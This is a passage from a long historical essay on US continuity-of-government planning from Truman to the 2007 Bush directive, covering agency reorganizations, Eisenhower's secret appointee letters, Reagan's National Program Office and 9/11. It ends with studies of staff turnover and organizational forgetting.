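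Congress could close some of these gaps by setting a deadline for appointing a director and naming an official to act in the meantime. Requiring a minimum staff would help less than it seems, because a president could meet the requirement with people who work mostly on other things. The most useful addition might be a career deputy who stays through a change of president and has a legal duty to keep the playbook current. The law would also have to restrict the White House's power to remove that deputy, because the White House sent career NSC staff home in January 2025.

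## Nuclear war continuity plans from Truman to Carter

Continuity of government means keeping constitutional government working after an attack or disaster disables the capital. American officials began planning for this in the early Cold War, alongside civil defense, which protects the population through shelters, warnings and evacuation. Between 1950 and 1979, presidents reorganized the agencies in charge of the two tasks five times.

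### What a continuity plan had to provide

President Truman gave the basic instruction in *Executive Order 10346* of April 1952, which the Truman Library has published. Every federal department had to plan how to keep its essential functions going in Washington and elsewhere during an attack. A department could not rely on people and equipment it had promised to civil defense. The president had to approve the Washington part of each plan, and the head of the department approved the rest.

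Departments had to decide which functions were essential, how many people each needed, and who would succeed to every key post. According to *Continuity of Government* by the Federation of American Scientists, departments checked their lines of succession every year. A few kept theirs secret, which would have made it harder for other agencies to tell whether someone claiming to be in charge really was.

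Under a 1947 law, twelve officials were in line for the presidency: the vice president, the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and nine cabinet members. But a list does not settle when a successor should take over. In June 1956 Eisenhower was unconscious for six hours during and after an operation. TIME reported that his staff improvised a "probably extralegal" procedure in which cabinet members waited by their telephones and Vice President Nixon was presumably ready to order retaliation.

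Departments also needed sites outside Washington, working communications, and draft orders for running a ruined economy. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959) assumes a Soviet attack that kills or fatally injures 48 million Americans, injures another 12 million, and leaves Washington unusable. It also assumes that the monetary system has collapsed in damaged areas and that people there are bartering and looting.

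D-Minus has ten appendices on subjects such as food, fuel, manpower and transport. Drafts of the necessary legal documents were distributed separately, so that nobody would have to write them after the attack. Local authorities would start rationing food at once, and the federal government would then take control of food production and of shipments between regions.

The scenario assumes that the hardest part of continuity planning has worked. The president's relocated office is functioning, and most relocation sites have escaped direct damage, though some have too few staff and poor links to their field offices.

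D-Minus also contains a secrecy rule that could have hidden the plan's owner from later officials. A department could copy its assignment into its own directive, but had to present the wording as its own and omit any mention of the plan. An official who found the directive years later would not have learned from it that the assignment belonged to a larger plan, or whom to ask for the current version.

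### Who held the plans

Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) in December 1950 with *Executive Order 10186*. The next year he moved some civil defense work from the National Security Resources Board to the FCDA with *Executive Order 10222* (Truman Library). In 1952 he ordered the board to set standards for continuity plans.

| Period | Civil defense | Continuity of the federal government |
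|---|---|---|
| To 1953 | FCDA | National Security Resources Board |
| 1953–1958 | FCDA | Office of Defense Mobilization (ODM) |
| 1958–1961 | Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization (OCDM) | OCDM |
| 1961–1973 | Department of Defense | Office of Emergency Planning, renamed Office of Emergency Preparedness in 1968 |
| 1973–1979 | Department of Defense | General Services Administration |
| From 1979 | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | FEMA |

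Continuity planning therefore changed owners four times and civil defense three times, not counting changes of name. The Office of Emergency Planning, for example, was the new name for what remained of OCDM after it lost civil defense, as a note by the Office of the Federal Register explains.

It is unclear how many of the National Security Resources Board's staff followed continuity planning to the Office of Defense Mobilization (ODM) in 1953. In 1958 Eisenhower merged all of ODM with all of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, so most of their people and offices probably moved to the new agency. It had about 1,700 staff in Washington, in Battle Creek, Michigan, and in eight regional offices. ODM's director, Gordon Gray, left to become Eisenhower's special assistant for national security affairs. Eisenhower assured him that the new agency's director would have the benefit of Gray's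 mobilization program.

President Kennedy separated civil defense from continuity planning again in July 1961. His Executive Order 10952 gave the main civil defense functions to the secretary of defense, but section 2(b) left continuity planning with the old agency, so its planners could keep their files and relocation sites. One of the defense secretary's aides ran civil defense at first, and Kennedy then nominated Steuart Pittman, a Washington attorney, to lead it. Another order in August dealt with food stockpiling (American Presidency Project).

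In 1973 President Nixon abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness, and continuity planning went to the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies. Even if every planner moved with it, they no longer worked in the Executive Office of the President. The best documented handover is the one to FEMA in 1979, when President Carter's *Executive Order 12148* transferred the records, property, personnel, positions and unspent money that belonged to each function.

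### Assignments without plans

According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), departments took Truman's order to prepare plans lightly and never drew up any "full-bodied plans" under it. The Federal Civil Defense Administration and the Office of Defense Mobilization spent their first few years mostly on internal organization. From 1954 both sent departments instructions that were often vague, and their demands sometimes conflicted. Neither had a master plan to measure progress against.

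The 1958 merger did not end the rivalry. One of OCDM's first tasks was to advise the president on how to clarify each department's duties. The agency drafted nine executive orders and cleared them with the departments, but they never reached Eisenhower for signature. On January 9, 1961, eleven days before he left office, Eisenhower authorized OCDM to issue the assignments itself. OCDM planned 32 assignments. When Kennedy took over, it had issued 14, 16 were awaiting clearance, and two were under negotiation.

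The unfinished orders left from the last days of the previous administration could easily have lapsed, but OCDM's new director, Frank Ellis, wanted to strengthen them by having Kennedy reissue them as executive orders. In February 1962 Kennedy signed orders giving emergency duties to the departments of the interior and agriculture, among others. The *Executive Orders Disposition Tables* show that Nixon replaced the interior and agriculture orders with a single order, number 11490, in October 1969. Carter kept that order in 1979 and put FEMA in charge of coordinating it. Three presidents had therefore readopted the assignments, though assigning a department to write a plan did not ensure that it had one that worked.

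### The private citizens with letters from Eisenhower

Eisenhower also made an arrangement that depended on particular people. A few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, he asked Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, to run the country's communications after a nuclear attack. Stanton had no government experience. He told Ye (2004), in *Ike's Plan to Let Business Leaders Take Over the Country*, that the breadth of the assignment startled him.

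On March 6, 1958, Eisenhower signed letters to six private citizens, two cabinet secretaries and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to *President Eisenhower Designated Private Citizens to Take Control of the Government* (2004), an announcement by CONELRAD, a website on Cold War culture. Later accounts give a total of ten letters, so at least one more probably followed in 1959. Each recipient would head an emergency agency. Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, was to head the communications agency, and Theodore Koop, a CBS vice president, was to run censorship.

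The idea had some merit, because an attack on Washington could kill much of the government in an hour. Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, told Ye that the president wanted competent people to reinforce whatever survived. *Eisenhower Had Plan for Continuity of Government*, Fox News' version of the same Associated Press story, reports that Eisenhower chose them partly for where they lived. He also chose friends, including his regular fishing companion, Aksel Nielsen.

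The appointees' letters allowed them to take office immediately in a national emergency but gave few details of their jobs, and Eisenhower asked them to keep the appointments secret. In July 1960, 28 months after the first letters, they met with OCDM to discuss staff for their agencies. That work had barely begun when Kennedy won the election.

Kennedy's White House was slow to deal with the letters. In late May 1961, four months after the inauguration, presidential assistant Frederick Dutton wrote to tell McGeorge Bundy, who held Gray's former post as national security adviser, that they existed. On August 19 Dutton wrote to Bundy again, beginning "You may recall", according to History News Network's *Atomic Secrets* (2006). He referred to ten private citizens, although three of the recipients had been officials. The reminder suggests that the White House had still not settled the matter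 after seven months in office.

The letters had no expiry date, so someone who knew about them could still have tried to use them. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall the week before Dutton's second memorandum. If war had followed, Stanton could have produced a letter from a former president authorizing him to run the country's communications, while an official Kennedy had chosen claimed the same job. Nobody had tested whether such a letter still had legal force. Survivors might have welcomed Stanton's help, but they would first have had to decide who was in charge.

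Kennedy eventually decided to relieve the group of its duties. He had good reasons, since he had not chosen its members and the public did not know about them. The plan had lacked an owner in the preceding months, when it was still in force but the president's national security adviser had to learn of it from a memorandum.

### Mount Weather and the executive reserve

Mount Weather, a government bunker in the Blue Ridge Mountains of Virginia, had a permanent staff to maintain its power, communications and living quarters, so it did not depend on anyone's memory of a conversation with Eisenhower. If a manager left, the agency could hire another, and an agency that took over the site also got the people who knew how it worked. Carter's order does not name Mount Weather, but the bunker passed to FEMA, which still runs it.

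Mount Weather still had an owner, but missiles made it less useful. Officials had to travel about 50 miles from Washington to reach it. D-Minus predicted between a few minutes and three hours' notice of bombers at the country's borders, and more in the interior, but cautioned that missiles might arrive without any warning. In such an attack, the bunker's technicians might have survived without any leaders to serve. Maintaining the bunker could not solve that problem, which required a different plan for the president and his successors.

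The National Defense Executive Reserve is a closer comparison with the Eisenhower appointees because it also recruited people from outside government for emergency posts. But it was a standing program that could replace members who died or lost interest. D-Minus counted on reservists to fill out the staff at relocation sites, and Carter's order made FEMA's director responsible for the reserve in 1979. The 1958 arrangement was therefore fragile because it rested on letters to particular people, with no office clearly responsible for replacing them or briefing a new president, rather than because it relied on private citizens.

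### Lost owners and lost interest

Officials disagreed about how ready the country was. In January 1961 Eisenhower praised the departing director of the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization (OCDM) for his achievements. All the states and 2,500 county and city governments had completed survival plans, 38 states had adopted continuity measures, and families had built more than a million fallout shelters. OCDM could warn every state within 15 seconds of detecting an attack.

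Eight months later, the House Committee on Government Operations described OCDM as an "orphan agency" with little money, low status and few accomplishments. Its staff, though often able and dedicated, had become resigned to unsympathetic leaders. Kennedy told Congress that the country had never adopted a consistent civil defense policy.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Eisenhower was mostly counting plans and equipment, while the committee was asking whether the government could protect people. Neither was neutral, since Eisenhower was thanking a departing official and the committee had campaigned for a national shelter program since 1956. But the committee's complaint that departments had no full plans is better evidence about preparedness than the number of completed local plans, because federal departments would have had to supply much of the help those local plans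 assumed.

Changing owners does not explain most of this weakness. The FCDA was responsible for civil defense for more than seven years without a reorganization, yet had little money or influence. The presidents and departments of the 1950s knew about civil defense and gave it a low priority. Some people rejected it on principle, arguing that only the power to strike back would prevent an attack and that shelters would take money from retaliatory forces.

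In 1961 Kennedy moved civil defense from the agency that had run it to the Defense Department, while also making it a higher priority. Congress appropriated four times as much for it as in fiscal year 1960. Spending later fell sharply, although the Defense Department kept the task until 1979.

A president who reads a shelter plan and cuts its budget has decided that the money is better spent elsewhere. Critics may disagree, but the plan has not been left without an office responsible for it. The letters to Stanton and the others were, at least for a few months. Sheltering the public and keeping the government running also needed different levels of support. A president could reject a national shelter program as futile and still need a successor, a working telephone and a department that knew which functions to keep going.

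Reorganization also caused some problems. When FCDA and ODM divided the work, neither could settle their competing claims on the same departments. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advised the government on both the 1958 and 1961 changes, said the merged agency then delegated too little to other departments, partly because its growth had created vested interests. Ellis told Kennedy in February 1961 that his staff was so preoccupied with running civil defense that planning and coordination tended to come second. Kennedy's split of the agency dealt with that problem but again required two agencies to cooperate. The House Committee on Government Operations worried that it would bring back the overlap of the 1950s.

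### Why Carter created FEMA

By the late 1970s, three agencies shared the work. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, in the Department of Defense, handled civil defense; the Federal Preparedness Agency, in the General Services Administration, handled continuity and mobilization; and the Federal Disaster Assistance Administration, in the Department of Housing and Urban Development, handled disaster relief. A state official preparing for floods and nuclear attack had to deal with more than one agency, while often needing the same shelters, radios and staff for both emergencies.

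*The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts, 2014) argues that civil defense agencies and their drills had a second purpose, responding to floods, fires and hurricanes. Local officials had used them this way for years. Scholars who judge the agencies only by their readiness for nuclear attack miss this. Regular disasters also gave staff a reason to keep their contacts and equipment current, which a nuclear war plan alone could not do.

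Carter brought the work together under one director. In March, he put a 1978 reorganization plan into effect with *Executive Order 12127* (1979). His July order, which covered accidents, natural disasters and war, moved the functions of all three agencies to FEMA. Wherever possible, departments were to receive emergency duties that extended their normal work. FEMA's director had to review their preparations and report to the president every year on the effectiveness of those preparations.

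The merger risked drawing attention away from nuclear war, since hurricanes come every year. Carter guarded against this by having the secretary of defense and the National Security Council oversee FEMA's civil defense policies. The arrangement gave the plans an owner with a duty to maintain them and access to the president, but it still relied on the director to fulfill that duty and use that access.

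Four of the executive orders that Carter's lawyers amended still assigned duties to the director of the Office of Emergency Planning, which had been renamed in 1968 and abolished in 1973. Another order may have redirected the duties in the meantime, but nobody had corrected the text. In one of the four, which dealt with defense mobilization, the lawyers had to replace the old title in fifteen places.

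## The continuity program from Reagan to September 11, 2001

FEMA had been in charge of continuity planning for less than a year when President Carter's advisers concluded that bunkers such as Mount Weather would probably not save a president's successors. The main relocation sites were publicly known, so the advisers assumed that the Soviet Union would target them with enough warheads to destroy them. The Reagan administration built a secret program to keep the successors moving instead. The organization that ran it lasted until 1994, and several people who had rehearsed with it were in office on September 11, 2001.

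### What Reagan inherited

The idea of mobile teams came from Carter's staff. In mid-1980 they compared submarines, ships, aircraft and land sites as refuges, according to *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, a declassified document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. A president might not reach a submarine in time, and enemy submarines could follow a ship. An aircraft had too few staff and too little communications capacity to run domestic affairs. The planners preferred small teams that would move at random with their radios between ordinary buildings, such as motels, schools and armories. They rated this option high for survival and low to moderate for cost, but called it only a starting point.

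According to the Office of the Historian, false alarms of a nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980 had made continuity planning more urgent. On June 30, 1980, Carter signed PD-58, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980). The directive required a presidency that could survive repeated attacks over a long period, command the armed forces, negotiate with the enemy and govern the country. A new Joint Program Office under the secretary of defense was to work with FEMA on a system that could support at least five presidential successors by 1984 and ten by the late 1980s.

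FEMA had tested the existing arrangements that May in an exercise called NINE LIVES, in which stand-ins for the successors dispersed from Washington. The agency's director, John Macy, found problems at almost every step. The legal details of succession were unclear, as was the procedure for deciding when to send people away and whom to send. The dispersal sites needed better communications and supplies, and the helicopter plans needed review. Carter's national security adviser forwarded Macy's findings to him in *Emergency Procedures for Presidential Succession* (Brzezinski, 1980), a month before Carter lost the election. Brzezinski assured Carter that five successors could already be dispersed with small support teams, but described this as an intermediate step.

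Reagan therefore inherited a directive, a program office and a list of known faults, but his own staff were less prepared. A gunman shot him on March 30, 1981, ten weeks into his presidency. Goldstein (2020), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, writes that the White House mishandled the crisis partly because key officials did not know the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which governs how a vice president takes over from a president who cannot do the job. When White House counsel Fred Fielding went through it with the cabinet members and aides in the Situation Room, "their eyes glazed over". Vice President George H. W. Bush was in Texas, and his plane had poor communications with the Situation Room.

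The previous summer, Macy had written that FEMA briefed everyone in the line of succession shortly after they took office. Those briefings covered evacuation and support. If FEMA continued them under Reagan, the cabinet had not learned from them who was in charge when the president was alive but unconscious.

### The National Program Office

In February 1982, the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* described an effective continuity program as an essential part of nuclear deterrence. An enemy has less reason to strike first if the strike will not leave the country leaderless. On September 14, Reagan signed the secret directive NSDD-55, which created the National Program Office. Only a committee chaired by Vice President Bush oversaw the office, according to The Black Vault, a website about declassified documents that relies here on Wikipedia.

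*The Armageddon Plan* (Mann, 2004) gives the fullest account of how the program worked. The office had its own building in the Washington area, a two-star general in charge, and a secret budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it spent on communications equipment. Oliver North, later the central figure in the Iran-contra scandal, handled the program on the NSC staff. *Doomsday Plan Dead* (Roanoke Times, 1994), a reprint of a New York Times story, puts the cost at $8 billion over 11 years, or about $730 million a year.

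On paper, few contingency plans have had a stronger owner. The office had money and staff, its only job was to keep the plan working, and the vice president could take its problems straight to Reagan. But it may not have been the only owner. The Times story attributes the planning to a Pentagon agency, the Defense Mobilization Systems Planning Activity, and Edwin Meese, Reagan's attorney general from 1985, remembered a "Continuity of Government" team in the Pentagon. These may be different names for the same people.

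The plan called for three teams, each named after a color. If nuclear war seemed imminent, they would leave Washington for three different places. The first team would take over the government. If the Soviet Union found and destroyed that team, the next would take over. Each team had about 50 federal officials from the State and Defense departments, the CIA and domestic agencies, along with a cabinet member ready to act as president.

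Each team also had an experienced chief of staff. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then head of a drug company, took part regularly in the 1980s. Both had been President Ford's chief of staff. The cabinet members changed from one exercise to the next, depending on who was free. They included the secretaries of agriculture and commerce, who had little experience of national security. Kenneth Duberstein, another team leader, said the chief of staff would have to train the acting president as well as run the staff.

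This arrangement made the plan less dependent on any one politician, but it raised the legal question that Macy had reported in 1980. Mann writes that in some circumstances the program would have used a secret procedure instead of the legal order of succession, which puts the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate ahead of the cabinet. One of the program's planners told Mann that they had decided not to reassemble Congress after an attack because it would be "easier to operate without them". A new Congress might also have elected a speaker with a better claim to the presidency than the secretary of agriculture.

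According to a viewer's transcript of ABC News' television program *The Armageddon Plan* (2004), Meese disagreed and said that the speaker and the president pro tempore were part of the plan. Both men could be right if the planners meant to follow the legal order of succession when they could find the people in it, and otherwise to use the nearest cabinet member. But an acting president whom Congress had never heard of would have needed legal authority, and Reagan did not ask Congress to change the law.

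### A week in the desert

Richard Clarke, who later became the White House counterterrorism chief, described to ABC an exercise from the program's early days. He got a call telling him to go to Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. A plane took his team across the country, and they ran to a smaller plane, which took them to a desert. Trucks eventually drove them to a city of tents, and Clarke did not know which state he was in.

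For a week the team pretended to be all that was left of the federal government. Nobody could go outside, because the scenario included fallout, and the telephones were not connected to anything. Their main task was to stop the war. They had to work out how to contact the Soviet leaders, and then how to be sure they had reached the real ones. In another exercise, a general contacted them and falsely claimed to be in charge in Moscow.

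The Americans also needed a way to prove to the Soviet Union that the person speaking for them controlled the armed forces. Members of the network and some allies could verify identities with passwords, but the Soviet Union could not. One solution was to announce that a particular American submarine would surface at a particular place and time. If it did, Moscow would know that the speaker was in control.

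The organizers invented difficulties as the exercise went on. They once intercepted a team's food convoy, and the team went without dinner. A senior official, such as an attorney general, who has been through this is likely to ask for a backup convoy. Clarke thought the exercises served both to train the participants and to find problems that the planners had missed.

Clarke's week was longer than the usual stint. Mann reports that each team served three or four days of an exercise that lasted nearly two weeks, then handed over to the next. The teams left at night to avoid Soviet satellites, sometimes with decoy convoys. The exercise that took Meese to Andrews before dawn on June 18, 1986, drew dozens of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House and the intelligence agencies. *Washington's secret Doomsday plans*, in The Week, also describes that exercise.

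The exercises could not reproduce one of the hardest choices, which was whether to leave one's family behind. Sally Katzen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, said that people asked to join the program learned that their families would stay behind, and some refused. She told ABC that Chief Justice Earl Warren had once turned down a place in an evacuation because he could not bring his wife. Others might have accepted a place in peacetime but changed their minds in a real evacuation.

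### What ended in 1994

The program easily survived its first change of president. When Bush won the 1988 election, its members were delighted because he already knew the program and probably would not reconsider it. He kept the exercises with small changes. Cheney became secretary of defense and stopped leading a team.

The collapse of the Soviet Union then removed the program's main purpose. Time reported that officials were reviewing the old relocation centers and planned to close some and turn others into offices or record stores. In April 1994 the New York Times reported that the project was due to end in less than six months. "On Oct. 1, it's history," a Pentagon official said. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Doomsday Project’ Reportedly Scrapped* relied on the New York Times report, so it is not independent confirmation.

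Mann writes that the Clinton administration considered even the threat of nuclear terrorism against the country's leaders farfetched and abandoned the program. The journalist James Bamford wrote much the same. Scott (2010), in *Is the State of Emergency Superseding the US Constitution?*, argues that both were wrong because they relied on the Times. In his view, the planning continued, with terrorists replacing the Soviet Union as the threat.

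PDD-67, which Clinton signed on October 21, 1998, supports Scott on the narrow point. Its policy section describes continuity planning as an existing program that would need continued effort, and names terrorist attack among the threats. Every department had to have an alternate headquarters that it could open within 12 hours, with or without warning, and operate for up to 30 days. An interagency group under the NSC was to review the program every year before the president sent his budget to Congress. The White House Military Office, which provides the president's transport and communications, led the operational parts, including joint training and exercises.

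But PDD-67 dates from 1998, so it cannot prove that nothing stopped in 1994. The Times described an organization preparing for a six-month nuclear war. PDD-67 does not require such preparation, and its 30-day limit suggests a much smaller program, although parts of the directive remain secret.

The budget figures support the same conclusion. Scott cites the journalist Andrew Cockburn, whose Pentagon source said that exercises continued under Clinton at more than $200 million a year. If that figure and the Times' total cover the same kinds of spending, the budget fell by about 70 percent. Most likely, the Pentagon closed its expensive nuclear war project in 1994, while the White House kept the relocation sites, the duty to plan for succession and some of the exercises.

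Cockburn's source also claimed that Republican hawks had filled the exercises and that the Clinton administration had "no idea what was going on". This is hard to believe, because Clarke worked for Clinton, took part in exercises in the 1990s and, according to Scott, drafted PDD-67. Katzen also served under Clinton. Scott notices this problem and suggests that the source meant a separate Defense Department team.

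Scott argues more broadly that continuity planning gave the White House secret powers, and that the Patriot Act, the expansion of detention camps and warrantless surveillance after 2001 carried out plans from the 1980s. His evidence is mostly that the later measures resemble what newspapers had reported about the earlier plans, and he concedes that there is "no way to determine" how many of the changes came from those plans. He also relies on Executive Order 12656 of 1988, which widened the planning from nuclear war to any national security emergency. The order required departments to prepare for more kinds of emergency, but it could not by itself give the president new powers.

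### September 11, 2001

Clarke told ABC that "the entire 'Continuity of Government' program was activated" that morning, as far as he knew for the first time outside an exercise. Every federal agency received an order to open and staff its alternate headquarters as soon as possible. Clarke does not say who gave the order. Scott attributes the key commands to Cheney, by then vice president.

On September 11, President George W. Bush was in Florida and wanted to return to Washington. Cheney, who was in the shelter beneath the White House, and the head of the Secret Service told him to stay away. Bush flew to the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska, from which he could have commanded all American forces. Government Executive's *Agencies implemented “armageddon” plan after 9/11 attacks* (2004) quotes Clarke's explanation that the flight, which Bush's critics saw as timid, was part of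 the plan.

Cheney also had House Speaker Dennis Hastert, other congressional leaders and several cabinet members taken to secure sites. Rumsfeld, who was again secretary of defense, sent his reluctant deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, to a bunker. Teams that had trained for the purpose left Washington that morning.

Gellman and Schmidt (2002) reported in *Shadow Government Is at Work in Secret* that after September 11 Bush had sent about 100 senior civilian managers to live and work outside the capital, out of fear that al-Qaeda might obtain a portable nuclear weapon. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Shadow government in hiding in case of attack* puts the number at 75 or more and reports that officials adapted the Cold War plan to terrorism after the attacks. Clarke said the administration kept the program on "warm stand-by" for well over a year.

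The plan separated the president, the vice president and the speaker, and got other leaders out of Washington within hours. Its most serious failure was in communications. Goldstein notes that Bush could not communicate reliably from Air Force One, much as his father had struggled on the vice president's plane in 1981. Between those two events, the continuity program had spent billions of dollars, largely on communications. That equipment was for teams on the ground and a special command aircraft, so an administration could improve it for a decade without fixing communications on the plane the president was using.

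Some cabinet members were also away from Washington before anyone tried to disperse them. The secretaries of state and the treasury were abroad, and the attorney general was traveling inside the country. The distance helped protect them, but it would have made it harder to assemble a majority of the cabinet, which the Twenty-Fifth Amendment requires before a vice president can take over from a president who cannot hand over power himself.

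A year after the September 11 attacks, and almost three years after the deadline in PDD-67, federal auditors examined the preparations of 38 agencies and found that none had done everything required, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In a second audit in 2004, one organization listed 399 essential functions, too many to establish what it would do first.

September 11 did not test the program's main purpose, because Bush and Cheney both survived. Nobody had to find an acting president, prove his identity to Moscow or run the country from a tent. Duberstein, who had left government, told ABC that he watched events and thought, "It's working," but the part he saw working was the evacuation.

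### Experienced people and standing arrangements

Mann argues that on September 11 Cheney and Rumsfeld were doing what they had rehearsed in the 1980s. Cheney partly confirmed this a few days later when he told NBC that "we did a lot of planning during the Cold War" for a nuclear incident. Their experience probably saved time. Wolfowitz did not want to leave, and a defense secretary who had never rehearsed an evacuation might have let him stay.

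But much of the response would probably have happened without the two men. The Secret Service gave Bush the same advice that Cheney did. The bunkers had permanent staff, the White House Military Office had held its duties since at least 1998, and the deploying teams had trained under Clinton or earlier. Katzen said she had known that day that officials would keep the president and vice president apart, send out a successor team, ground aircraft and close the borders. She was speaking in hindsight, in 2004, but if she could predict these moves from her own training, they were part of the plan and didn't depend on what the two men remembered.

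Those two men were also there by luck. Cheney had left the teams in 1989, Rumsfeld had been a businessman for most of the intervening years, and a slightly different result in the 2000 election would have kept both out of office. Clarke is a more useful example for anyone designing such a program because he stayed in government under presidents of both parties, took part in the exercises and was on duty in the White House when the attack came.

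### Directives after 2001

Presidents have issued many directives on continuity policy. The Congressional Research Service (2007) lists two by Kennedy, two by Nixon and PD-58 by Carter, and traces the first to an NSC relocation plan, NSC 5521. On May 9, 2007, George W. Bush added his own, numbered both NSPD-51 and HSPD-20. The White House's *National Security and Homeland Security Presidential Directive* (2007) created a single National Continuity Coordinator to develop federal policy and see that departments carried it out. It also defined "National Essential Functions", which gave departments a common standard for deciding what to keep going.

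| Directive | President | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| PD-58 (1980) | Carter | A steering group under the NSC staff, with a Joint Program Office under the secretary of defense and separate duties for FEMA |
| NSDD-55 (1982) | Reagan | The National Program Office, under Vice President Bush's committee |
| PDD-67 (1998) | Clinton | An NSC working group for policy, the White House Military Office for operations, and FEMA for coordinating civilian departments |
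| NSPD-51/HSPD-20 (2007) | George W. Bush | A National Continuity Coordinator |

Bush's directive revoked PDD-67 "including all Annexes thereto", according to SourceWatch's *National Security and Homeland Security Presidential Directive*. This was proper re-adoption because officials knew which instructions had ended and which had replaced them, whereas Kennedy's staff had spent months with Eisenhower's secret letters still in circulation. But a coordinator can lose influence in a later administration, so the 2007 improvement would last only if the next president took an interest in it.

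### Secrecy and oversight

The program was secret for a good military reason. The teams moved because the Soviet Union knew where the bunkers were, and moving would have been useless if the Soviets also knew the new locations. Meese said nobody would have wanted hundreds of senators to know about the program.

Secrecy may also have protected the program from politics. Congress had underfunded public civil defense for years, while the secret program spent hundreds of millions of dollars annually with little debate. But secrecy did not save it in 1994, when the people who knew about it decided that the threat had gone. The 1989 handover was easy because the new president had supervised the program himself. A newcomer would have had to learn about it from the few people allowed to explain it.

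Secrecy also caused practical problems. The project combined more than 20 programs so secret that only a handful of people knew about each. Bruce Blair, a former Strategic Air Command officer, told the Times that "no one knew what anyone else was doing" and that planners struggled to learn even the technical details of some plans. The White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department could not coordinate even in peacetime. Mann mentions allegations that the contracts involved waste and abuse and that the equipment malfunctioned. A congressional committee with access to the accounts might have caught some of these problems.

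Congress occasionally learned a little about the program. During the Iran-contra hearings in 1987, Representative Jack Brooks asked North about newspaper reports of a plan to suspend the Constitution in an emergency. Senator Daniel Inouye, who was presiding, stopped him because the subject was classified and suggested a closed session. Inouye evidently knew something about the program. But in 2007 the White House twice refused to show the new directive's secret annexes to Representative Peter DeFazio, a member of the Homeland Security Committee, even though the committee's chair had signed the second request.

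A few members of Congress with security clearances could have examined the contracts and the succession procedure without learning where the teams went. The succession procedure most needed outside review, because the public and the armed forces would have had to accept its result in an emergency. Katzen insisted that the program followed the law, but people who might have disagreed could not read the plans.

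Such a review might have found errors like those in another set of plans. After Reagan was shot in 1981, his lawyers wrote a manual on what to do if a president became unable to serve. The staffs of George H. W. Bush and Clinton inherited it, and when Fielding returned to the White House late in George W. Bush's presidency, he found an updated version bound and distributed to important locations. The handover succeeded, but when the early versions became public through freedom of information requests, Goldstein found legal mistakes that had passed from one administration to the next. One was a doubt about whether the Twenty-Fifth Amendment applies when a president is healthy but cut off from the government. Goldstein says it does. If Air Force One had lost contact for several hours on September 11, that doubt could have delayed the transfer of power to Cheney.

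## What studies of staff turnover have measured

Researchers measure the effect of turnover by comparing many workplaces. They have done this with schools, shipyards, ambulance companies and federal agencies, though none of the studies below tested a contingency plan. The White House cases can't provide the same evidence, because no one can observe how early 2020 would have gone with the pandemic directorate still open, and Tenpas's counts of departures show how often people left but not what effect their leaving had.

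### Close elections in Brazil

When a new party wins a mayor's office in Brazil, it often replaces municipal staff well below the top. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) measured what happened to pupils' test scores afterwards. Comparing all the towns that changed party with all those that didn't would be misleading, because voters may throw out a mayor over a failing local economy, which could itself lower test scores.

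They therefore used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing towns where the mayor's party barely lost with towns where it barely won. Chance largely decides a margin of a few dozen votes, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything except who took office. If their test scores then differ, the change of party is the likely cause.

The method fails if mayors can rig close counts, because the towns where they narrowly won would then be unusual. Rigging would also produce more narrow wins than narrow losses. Akhtari and colleagues tested for an excess of narrow wins in an online appendix and found almost none, although the margin of error would allow one of about 12 percent.

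Where a new party took over, it appointed new managers and new ordinary staff in several services. A companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, reports that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher than in towns that kept the same party, and that the hiring took place in the first few months. In municipally controlled schools, staff replacement rose and test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 48th or 47th.

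The effect on each pupil is small, but the evidence for it is good. Local schools outside the municipality's control showed no change, whereas a recession or flood after the election would have hurt their pupils too. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

The design measures the effect of a new party, not of staff replacement alone, and a new party may also change budgets or school policy. Staff replacement is still the most likely explanation. The new staff may know less than the people they replaced. Or, as the theoretical paper *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) argues, officials who expect to be replaced anyway may have little reason to earn a good reputation, and replacement can then become a self-fulfilling habit. Handover notes can restore lost knowledge of a contingency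 plan, but they won't motivate an official who sees no point in updating a plan she won't be there to use.

Akhtari and colleagues limit their conclusion to governments that do not protect their staff from politics. Most American civil servants keep their jobs when the president changes, so the Brazilian figures are a poor guide to a normal presidential transition. They are more relevant to January 2025, when the White House sent home career staff from the National Security Council.

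### How fast an organization forgets

Factories usually get faster as they repeat the same work. Organizational forgetting is the loss of part of that gain. In the standard model, an organization has a stock of experience that shrinks by a fixed share each month while new work adds to it:

*E*ₜ = *λE*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Here *E*ₜ is the stock in month *t*, *q*ₜ is the experience gained that month, and *λ* is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If work stops, *q*ₜ is zero, and after *n* months the organization has *λ*ⁿ of its original stock left.

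The best-known estimates come from American shipyards in the Second World War, which built large numbers of similar cargo ships. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month. Peter Thompson later put the loss at 3 to 6 percent, according to a passage by the scholar César Hidalgo that kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. The two ranges give very different results for a year without work:

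| Monthly loss | Left after one year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Argote and colleagues, high) | 3% | 2.4 months |
| 15% (Argote and colleagues, low) | 14% | 4.3 months |
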